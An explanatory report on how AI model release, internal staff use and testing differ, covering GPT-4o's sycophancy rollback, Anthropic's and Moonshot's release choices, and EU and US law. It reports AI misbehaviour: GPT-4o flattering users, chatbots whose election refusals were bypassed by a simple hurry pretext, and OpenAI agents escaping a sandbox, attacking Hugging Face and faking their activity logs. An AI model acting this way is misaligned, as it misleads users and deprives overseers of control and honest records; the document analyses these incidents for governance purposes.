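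Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* acknowledged that an API may give different answers from a web interface, but pointed out that many developers build apps on these APIs. A voter may therefore unknowingly use the model without the maker's own safeguards. A test through the API is good evidence about those apps if their developers have added little of their own. To learn how the maker's app behaves, researchers need to test that app. AlgorithmWatch, which studied chatbots' answers about state elections, also concluded that API access alone does not allow fully realistic research.

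NPR separately asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, posing as voters with different politics. All five declined at first. When NPR claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a quick list, every chatbot except Google's Gemini named candidates who matched the voter's stated views. The refusals were easy to get around, but an outsider cannot tell from the transcripts whether a refusal came from the model's training or from its instructions, and only the company knows which of the two it would have to fix.

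### Changes under an unchanged name

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. Each involved new post-training, so the weights changed while the name stayed the same. The April 2025 update made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring process rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI had added a rating based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main rating, which had kept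 flattery in check.

The automated tests before launch generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

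The A/B test gave no warning because it measured whether users were pleased, and training had rewarded the model for pleasing them. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. The safety tests that could stop a launch were also unlikely to help, because they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and flattery harms people who have no bad intentions.

OpenAI released the update to all users on April 24 and 25. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users soon complained that it praised them excessively and supported delusions and destructive ideas. The problem was serious because, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

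Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the worst of its flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with revised instructions, and the old weights again. Researchers who tested it on Saturday and on Wednesday could have correctly reached opposite conclusions about whether it flattered users.

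OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and decided that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, because it had not publicised this one in advance and had put too little information in its release notes.

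Fable 5 changed even sooner after its release on June 9, 2026. By June 11, Anthropic had replaced the safeguard against using the model to develop rival frontier models. Unlike the original, the new safeguard worked like Fable's other filters and passed blocked requests to an Opus model. Anthropic's list of corrections to the system card mentions no change to the weights or the name. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, since it no longer applied to the public product.

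Anthropic recorded this change in a dated list. This is good practice because a reader can work out which version a test covered, as long as the tester also gave a date.

### What release makes visible

Once a product is public, outsiders can find failures that the company's own tests missed. User complaints about GPT-4o helped expose within days a problem that weeks of testing might not have found. Outside researchers can test more systematically. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes how the Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested ChatGPT and Gemini during Hungary's 2026 election, using five invented voters. When given a detailed profile of someone who agreed with the opposition party Tisza, ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of tests.

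Such research can lead to repairs. AlgorithmWatch helped Microsoft improve its safeguards, and Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Companies' incident reports can reveal more about causes, as OpenAI's account of GPT-4o did. Lawsuits and prosecutions can reveal what a company would prefer to keep private, because a court can demand evidence. In the AlienChat case, the Shanghai court examined the developers' altered system prompts, which the app's users could not see.

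However, outsiders often find a failure without being able to explain it. The Hungarian researchers saw no evidence that anyone had deliberately disadvantaged Tisza. They thought safety filters, language processing, gaps in the training data or the party's rapid rise since 2024 could each have contributed. Each would need a different fix, and only the company could test them separately.

Outsiders may not know which version they are testing. During an A/B test, two people who open the same app on the same day can reach different models. Outsiders also cannot see how often a filter blocks legitimate requests or what happens in other people's conversations. Complaints provide only some of this information, because people report only the harms they notice. A voter who misses registration after a chatbot gives a false deadline may never connect the two, and a person who enjoys being flattered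 has no reason to complain.

### Partner access and Claude Mythos Preview

Developers can also limit a release to selected partners or publish the weights for anyone to download. The table compares both options with an ordinary hosted service.

| | Hosted service | Access for selected partners | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GPT-4o in ChatGPT; Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
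| Who can use it | Almost anyone with an account | Organisations the developer has approved | Anyone who can run the files or find a company that does |
| What limits misuse | Filters, refusal training and account bans | Vetting, contract terms and monitoring | What the weights can and will do, plus any safeguards a user or host adds |
| Who can study it | Anyone, through the product | Partners and invited evaluators | Anyone, including the weights themselves |
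| How the developer can correct a mistake | Change or withdraw the product for everyone | Change it, or end a partner's access | Publish a better version, which people may ignore |

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic wanted defenders to use this ability before attackers had it, and its terms limited the partners to using the model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction.

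The filters on the partners' version monitored three kinds of use: those with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm; risky work that can be legitimate, such as developing exploits; and common tasks, such as searching for flaws. Anthropic chose not to block any of these automatically, because a defender may need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. It relied on having chosen trustworthy partners and on being able to react if the monitoring revealed misuse.

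Anthropic moved its tests of political bias and users' wellbeing to an appendix of the system card because the model's audience was small. That was sensible for a model used by security engineers, but the tests mattered again when the company prepared a related model for the public.

The number of partners grew quickly, and at the start of June 9to5Mac (2026) reported an expansion to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Vetting becomes harder as the number rises, since every organisation has employees who could misuse their access or lose their passwords. A headline on the news aggregator Feedbagel reported that unauthorised users had reached the model despite the controls, but gave no details of how.

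A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model this capable. Anthropic had since built filters that it trusted to block dangerous use by the public. The new model was no weaker than Mythos Preview and, without its filters, scored modestly above it in tests such as exploit development. As released, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Opus 4.8 answered most of those requests.

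### Published weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

On October 23, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and API, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the full weights by November 4. The weights appeared on Hugging Face that day, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but two special conditions may require large businesses to get a separate agreement or display the model's name.

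Moonshot could use a filter to block hacking requests to its hosted version, as Anthropic does, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filter and train the model not to refuse. Moonshot therefore tried to reduce what the model could do.

Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the ability to security material in two stages of training and removed that material from both, while keeping general programming tasks. To measure the effect, it tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice.

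A version trained with the material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The removal doubled the share of unsolved tasks, but the released model could still exploit most of the flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%. Removing the material prevented about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The effect may have been so limited because programming and hacking draw on many of the same skills.

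Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights more capable of hacking than any existing model, a more modest aim than making the model harmless, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The released version, K3.1 Pro, meets a similar standard among open models. On Moonshot's test, it scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open rival that scored 85.7%, while the version with the security material would have scored above it. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders check their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines.

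The comparison with closed models is less reassuring, because it can confuse trained models with products. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a British and American government evaluation, found that K3 was well behind the leading American models. But it tested the American models without the filters that the public versions have. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker who cannot get past the filters of a stronger hosted model may therefore get more help from a weaker model with published weights. For this attacker, the right comparison is between K3.1 Pro without filters and the closed products with them.

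### Why recall fails once the weights are public

The developer of a hosted product keeps the weights and gives outsiders only the service built around them. Publishing the weights largely removes this difference, because anyone who downloads them has the same trained model as the developer and can build a different product from it, choosing the instructions, the tools and whether to keep any records. European law may impose duties on someone who modifies the model, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing them.

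Some difference remains because a developer may keep other versions private, as Moonshot did when it published the version that scored 81% but not the one that scored 90.5%. Many people will also use K3.1 Pro through a hosting company, since few can afford the computers needed to run a model with about 2.8 trillion parameters. A host can add filters and ban accounts, but an attacker can look for a host that does neither or, with enough money, run the model privately.

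Agarwal (2026) compared two ways of running Kimi K3 and found materially different safety test results. One was Moonshot's own service, with a filter and with the model's reasoning switched on. The other was another company's service, which ran the official weights without that filter and with reasoning off. Because both settings differed, the comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect.

If Moonshot discovers a dangerous flaw in K3.1 Pro, it can change its own app within hours. It can also publish a corrected version and ask Hugging Face to take down the old files. But existing copies will keep working, and the licence allows their owners to pass them on. Other companies' sites may also host the files, as a Dell site on Hugging Face does with Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. People who want a safer model may switch, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old version. Moonshot also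 has no list of everyone it would need to warn.

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o for all its users in about a day because the users had never held a copy. Anthropic's access controls were similarly effective in 2026. Anthropic first announced that Mythos 5 was unavailable and later that a set of American organisations had it back, according to notices collected on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Customers had no way to keep using the model in the meantime.

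That dependence is also a good argument for published weights. If a hospital runs its own copy, the model won't disappear or become more flattering overnight, and a researcher can repeat a test years later on exactly the same weights. Malicious users who have a copy also keep it unchanged.

A developer can reduce the risk by offering the model as a hosted service first, as Moonshot did for 12 days with K3.1 Pro. During that time, the developer can still change the model or decide not to publish the weights. The British and American testers published their assessment of K3 on July 23, one week after the hosted release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Four days is very little time to retrain a model of that size, so a longer hosted period would make such a warning more useful.

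## European law and the moment a model is placed on the market

The European Union's AI Act grew out of the EU's product safety laws, and most of its duties begin when a company puts something on the market or into use. That moment is easy to identify for a chatbot on sale in Europe, but lawyers disagree about whether a model used only by the developer's staff ever counts as being on the market or in use.

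The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postpones the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It does not change the wording that determines whether the Act covers a model in training, under test or in staff use, so earlier legal analysis of that wording is still relevant.

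### Two regulated objects and two starting points

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. It defines a system much as Sun and colleagues do. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. Heron's weights would be a general-purpose model, and its public app would be a system.

The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The heaviest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as identifying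 people by their faces or assisting judges. An agent that writes code for its developer would not normally count as high-risk, so the duties for models matter more in that case.

"Placing on the market" means making a model or system available on the Union market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to whoever will use it or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company that builds a system and runs it in its own Paris office has therefore probably put it into service without selling anything. The Act has no equivalent term for models, and most of the dispute about internal use comes from this gap.

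Under a new rule in the Omnibus, the same weights may be lawful in a laboratory but unlawful in a product that lacks adequate safeguards. The rule bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It is not meant to stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. But if a system's makers could foresee that it would produce such images, even though they did not intend it to, they break the rule by releasing it without adequate safeguards, which can include refusal training and filters.

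### What each provision does

The table applies the main provisions to a general-purpose model at four stages. It follows the amended text, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, and adds Recital 97. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article.

| Provision | In training | Under test | In staff use | On sale in the EU |
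|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1), scope | Does not yet apply | Does not yet apply | Probably covers a system that staff use in the EU; coverage of the model is disputed | Covers the model and the system |
| Article 2(6), scientific research | Exempts a model built only for science | Exempts a model built only for science | Exempts it only if science is also its sole use | Gives no exemption, since a sale has another purpose |
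| Article 2(8), work before release | Exempts the work | Exempts the work, except tests in real-world conditions | Stops applying once the company puts the system into service | No longer applies |
| Article 3(11), putting into service | Not yet relevant | Not yet relevant | Includes a company's own use in the EU | Includes direct supply to a customer for first use |
| Article 3(63), definition of a general-purpose model | Leaves out models used for research and development | Leaves out models used for research and development | Disputed if the staff are doing research | Includes the model |
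| Recital 97, start of the duties for models | No duties yet | No duties yet | Duties may start through the system, with an exception for some internal processes | Duties apply |

Article 2(1) applies to providers that place a system on the market or put it into service in the Union, wherever they are based. It also applies to "deployers", the people or organisations that use a system under their own authority, if they are in the Union. Providers and deployers elsewhere are covered if someone uses the system's output in the Union. For a general-purpose model, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market.

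### Tests in real-world conditions

Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act defines these as temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. One example would be a hospital trial of a system that helps doctors diagnose patients.

A company's trial of an AI system does not count as placing it on the market or putting it into service, as long as the company meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60, which include having a testing plan. Article 60 used to cover only systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification. The European Parliament and Council amended it to cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices as well. The amendment also lets member states authorise similar trials for other products,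 including machinery.

These arrangements do little to help a company that wants to try a general chatbot on a few thousand Europeans, because Article 60 covers only high-risk systems. Giving those people access would probably count as placing the chatbot on the market, even if the company called it a test.

The definition also fits the incidents of summer 2026 poorly. OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox, and it was measuring their hacking skill, not checking whether a product complied with European law. If a similar test in the EU harmed an outside company, the developer could argue that the test was still exempt research. A regulator might reply that the conditions were real, whatever the developer had planned. Even if the developer won, the research would still have to comply with other EU law under Article 2(8).

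### The case for covering staff use

Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* makes the most detailed case that the Act can apply when a company's own staff use its model. It became a chapter of a legal commentary in May 2026, and Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier version. Both treat the question as open.

For systems, the best argument that the Act covers internal use is the phrase "own use in the Union". A developer that gives its engineers in Dublin an internal coding agent has supplied a system for its own use there, and the Act does not expressly exclude internal use. The purpose of the phrase "own use" would be hard to explain if it did not include a company using a system it had built.

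Pistillo also argues that the developer may have placed the agent on the market. The EU's general guide to product rules defines commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 regulation on deforestation includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. On this reading, giving a tool to one's own staff could count as placing it on the market. Pistillo admits that this strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and removes most of the difference between the Act's two starting points.

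Two further arguments depend on geography. The first is that staff in the EU might count as deployers, but employees normally use a system under the company's authority, so the company or its European subsidiary seems a more natural candidate. The second is that the rule on output might apply if an agent runs abroad and the developer sends the agent's research results to European colleagues who use them.

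The argument is harder to make for the model itself. Article 2(1) does not mention putting a model into service, and Article 3(63) leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97 and has four steps:

1. Staff rarely work with bare weights. The developer adds tools, permissions and an interface, which makes the model part of a system.
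2. When staff in the EU start using that system, the developer puts it into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply.

Pistillo adds that the alternative would be strange, because the Act would cover internal systems built on narrow, less capable models but exempt those built on the most capable ones.

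### The case against, and the research exception

Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) exempts work on a system only until it goes into service, so the exemption ends when staff start using the system for real work, even if they are still testing it. The exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) applies only if a company developed the model specifically for that purpose and uses it for nothing else.

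The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, Article 2(6) might exempt a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but it would not exempt one that helps a company train better products or use its chips more efficiently.

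This analogy is weak. Computing has no obvious equivalent of REACH's one-tonne limit, and some science is done on an enormous scale, as Pistillo acknowledges, citing the Large Hadron Collider. EU data protection law also interprets scientific research broadly, to include privately funded work and technological development. However, the narrow reading does not depend on REACH, because Article 2(6) contains the words "specifically" and "sole", and Recital 25 adds that other AI systems used for research should remain subject to the Act. A general coding model would not qualify for the exemption even if some of its users were scientists.

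### Where the reasoning is weakest

The third step of the argument about models is the most open to challenge. Recital 97 also contains an exception, under which the duties should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes the exception in a footnote but does not address it in the main argument.

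Pistillo also cites the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which the Commission published in July 2025 to interpret these rules, as listing a model "used for internal processes" among the examples of placing on the market. As Pistillo cites it, this example lacks the same condition. The Commission's FAQ limits the example to internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

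The outcome may therefore depend on what "essential" means. A model that monitors a public chatbot for misuse could easily qualify. Claude writes most of Anthropic's internal code, so the company might struggle to argue that this use is not essential to its products. But a court could decide that a process is essential only if the company could not provide the product without it, and AI companies sold chatbots before models wrote most of their code. The condition would be even harder to apply to experiments on a successor that may never go on sale.

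Another problem is how much legal weight a recital carries. Pistillo rejects a broad reading of the research exception based on Recital 109 because a recital cannot depart from the articles. A developer could make the same objection to using Recital 97 to extend duties to a model that Article 3(63) seems to leave out. Pistillo could fairly reply that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, but a court would have to accept that reading.

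The line between testing and use is also unclear. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which describes giving staff several versions during late training "for provisional internal use and evaluation". Article 2(8) does not specify how many employees may use a model, or for how long, before evaluation becomes use. A developer could describe months of ordinary work as testing, particularly if it recorded failures throughout.

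Given these difficulties, Pistillo's conclusion that Article 2(1) sets a "clear-cut rule" is too confident, though the Omnibus has since given it a little support. Article 75(1) now gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees advanced models, exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This authority extends to the provider when it uses the system itself, so legislators clearly expected some companies to be both provider and user. But such a company might be using its own public product, so the change does not settle whether the Act covers a system that nobody outside the company can use.

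The Act probably covers systems that staff use in the EU, but it is much less certain that its duties for general-purpose models apply to the models inside those systems. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

### What the Code of Practice asks before and at market entry

Developers can show that they meet the duties for general-purpose models by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that don't sign it must show this in some other way, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them if they do not comply.

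The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. Some of its measures cover a model's whole life, including development before release. Signatories must assess the risks throughout, and may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they judge those risks acceptable. If Heron's developer found an unacceptable risk at checkpoint 3, it could not wait until launch to address the risk. The risks to consider include a model's ability to automate AI research, which may matter most inside the company.

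The detailed Model Report comes later, when the developer places the model on the market. It goes to the AI Office. According to Pistillo, it must describe:

- how people have used the model and are expected to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models;
- which versions the developer sells or uses, and how their risks and safeguards differ;
- in broad terms, how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

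For Heron, the report would describe the staff version and the public product side by side, which would help the AI Office avoid mistaking one's results for the other's. But the report might arrive after staff had used the model for months, as OpenAI's staff did with GPT-4.

The AI Office may learn of a model before it is placed on the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of it becoming known that the model will. For a model bound for the European market, the notification could therefore come during training.

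These early duties apply only if the Act covers the model. A developer planning a European launch has to meet them even if the launch is a year away, but one that never intends to release the model can argue that neither the notification duty nor the code applies. OpenAI could have made this argument about the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

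Many companies adapt models that others have made. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does this becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its changes take more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose an open model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which puts the threshold at 10²⁴ operations. The table shows what would happen to three companies that modify the model.

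| Modification | Operations used | Share of the original | Provider of a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | 10²⁰ | 0.003% | No |
| Specialising in medical questions | 4 × 10²³ | 13% | No |
| Extensive further training | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes |

According to the European Commission, the third company would have to document its changes and new training data but not the whole model. The duties do not apply to the first company, and results of this kind are why Sun and colleagues have doubts about the threshold.

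The Commission may have some room to act in such a case. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that the main test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the one-third threshold is only an indication. The Commission's FAQ, however, presents the threshold as the way to identify the exceptional cases in which a modifier becomes a provider, so a company that had used 0.003% could reasonably expect not to be treated as one.

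The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that everything the developer builds from one large pre-training run belongs to the same model, before and after release. Heron's checkpoints and its helpful-only version are therefore legally one model, even though they behave differently. By the same reasoning, the flattering version of GPT-4o would be an update to an existing model and would not count as a new placing on the market.

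This rule can also bring some use by staff under the code. After Heron's release, checkpoint 9 is a later version of a model that the Act already covers, so the code's lifelong measures should apply to it even if only employees use it. If the developer starts a new pre-training run and does not release the resulting model, the developer can again argue that the Act does not cover it.

### A foreign model with some staff in Europe

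Suppose Heron's developer is based in Canada and has never released Heron. Its 900 engineers use the model for coding and AI research, and 40 of them work in Dublin. Training took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act would presume systemic risk if it covered the model.

Article 2(8) exempts the developer's work from the Act while it trains Heron and tests it in a sandbox. If the developer then gives access only to its Canadian engineers, it has not put a system into service for its own use in the Union. The Act could still apply if colleagues in Dublin used the output, for example by building on code Heron had written.

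Once the Dublin engineers can use Heron themselves, the developer has probably put a system into service in the Union, because the engineers type their requests and receive the answers in Dublin. The developer might argue that the "use" takes place in Canada, where the model runs, and Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" is unsettled. The exception for scientific research would not help, even if the Dublin office did only basic science, because the developer built Heron for general work and not specifically for research.

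The system alone would create only modest duties, because a coding agent is not normally high-risk, though the developer would have to support its staff's understanding of AI. The larger duties depend on whether the model also counts as placed on the market under Recital 97. If the Dublin engineers use Heron to maintain a product that the company sells, that use may be essential to the product, and the AI Office could demand risk assessments and a Model Report. If they use it only for experiments on an unreleased successor, the developer has a good argument that the process is purely internal.

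The developer could avoid most of this uncertainty by withdrawing Dublin's access and keeping Heron's output out of the Union. Thieves could still steal the weights and use them against Europeans. If an agent running on Heron escaped and attacked a European company, the developer could argue that the Act did not apply because nobody in the Union was using Heron's output.

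## United States law on release, internal use and government testing

American law on advanced AI comes mostly from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then agreed with the legislature on changes that brought it close to California's law, often word for word. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

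Both laws expressly address models that only a developer's staff use, though it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act does. Developers publish reports only on the models they release, and give the state a confidential summary for internal use.

### Who is covered and what "deploy" means

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At 4 × 10²⁵ operations, Heron would fall under neither state law. If its training instead took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, its maker would count as a frontier developer from the start of the training run, provided it intended to use that much computing power. The total includes both the original run and later fine-tuning, so Heron's helpful-only version would also be a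 frontier model, however little extra training it needed. Most of the demanding duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

California defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. This is close to what Sun and colleagues call a system, so a developer would struggle to argue that the law excludes the tools around the weights. However, the law's computing threshold makes sense only for the weights.

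Both laws define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving METR access to a model for testing is therefore not deployment. Anthropic almost certainly did deploy Claude Mythos Preview when it gave the model to selected organisations for security work, even though the public could not use it. A developer's own engineers are not third parties, so a company can use a model internally for years, even to write most of its code, without deploying it.

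### What a developer owes at release and for internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new model, covering things such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The developer does not need anyone's approval, and it may publish the report at the same time as it deploys the model, so outsiders may have no chance to read the report before deployment.

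These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's wrong registration deadlines were failures of released products, but neither comes close to meeting this definition.

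A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights and how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to or how far they rely on its output.

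Companies have some freedom to interpret these duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53, applies its risk assessments to models that outsiders can use. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 mentions circumvention as one example of a risk from internal use. Another would be an employee using a helpful-only model to design a pathogen, where the model would not have circumvented anything. OpenAI may cover such cases under its other policies, but the framework's wording is narrower than the statute's.

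The table compares the two laws, using the text of New York State Senate's *S. 8828* for New York.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Due at release | Public transparency report | The same |
| Due for internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
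| Who can see that summary | State staff who need to know; exempt from public records requests | Authorised state staff; also exempt, but the state may pass it to other government bodies |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
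| Registration | None | Large developers must file a statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but the laws set no minimum standard for an assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a rule of this kind rewards a company for assessing less, or less rigorously. A developer that did no assessments would probably break its own published framework, and the state could fine it for that, but superficial assessments might be enough to comply with the framework.

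The fines are also small. For a company only just large enough to be covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of the wording

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when SB 53 was in force and the RAISE Act was not. Both laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, as does Illinois's SB 315, so on this point all three can be judged together. Any of the following counts:

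- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

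Nobody was injured at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited, so only the last item could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has since reported that METR's investigation found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is deception by any ordinary standard, so this condition now looks easier to meet.

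The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and it applies only to this one type of incident. Some reports suggested a broader exception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and the task did not involve deceiving OpenAI. If a model under test caused a death, the developer would have to report it, just as it would for a product.

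Apollo Research builds situations to tempt a model into deceiving its developer. The limited exception makes sense because companies would have a reason to run fewer of these tests if every successful deception created a legal incident.

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to satisfy is that the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, because a break-in with modest damage is a long way from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. But the condition concerns what an incident demonstrates about future risk, not how much harm it did. In this incident, about 700 agents found unknown flaws in the software that was supposed to contain them, then attacked a company with nobody directing them. OpenAI's own framework lists "autonomous discovery and exploitation of unknown vulnerabilities" and "self-directed campaign orchestration" as examples of its highest tier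 of cyber risk. The full tier requires more, including success against hardened targets, so the comparison does not settle whether the condition is met, but it makes the case for reporting stronger than it looked in July.

California's government took the opposite view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR's findings about the faked logs came out later that month. The state's attorney general has since opened an investigation. No court has interpreted the definition.

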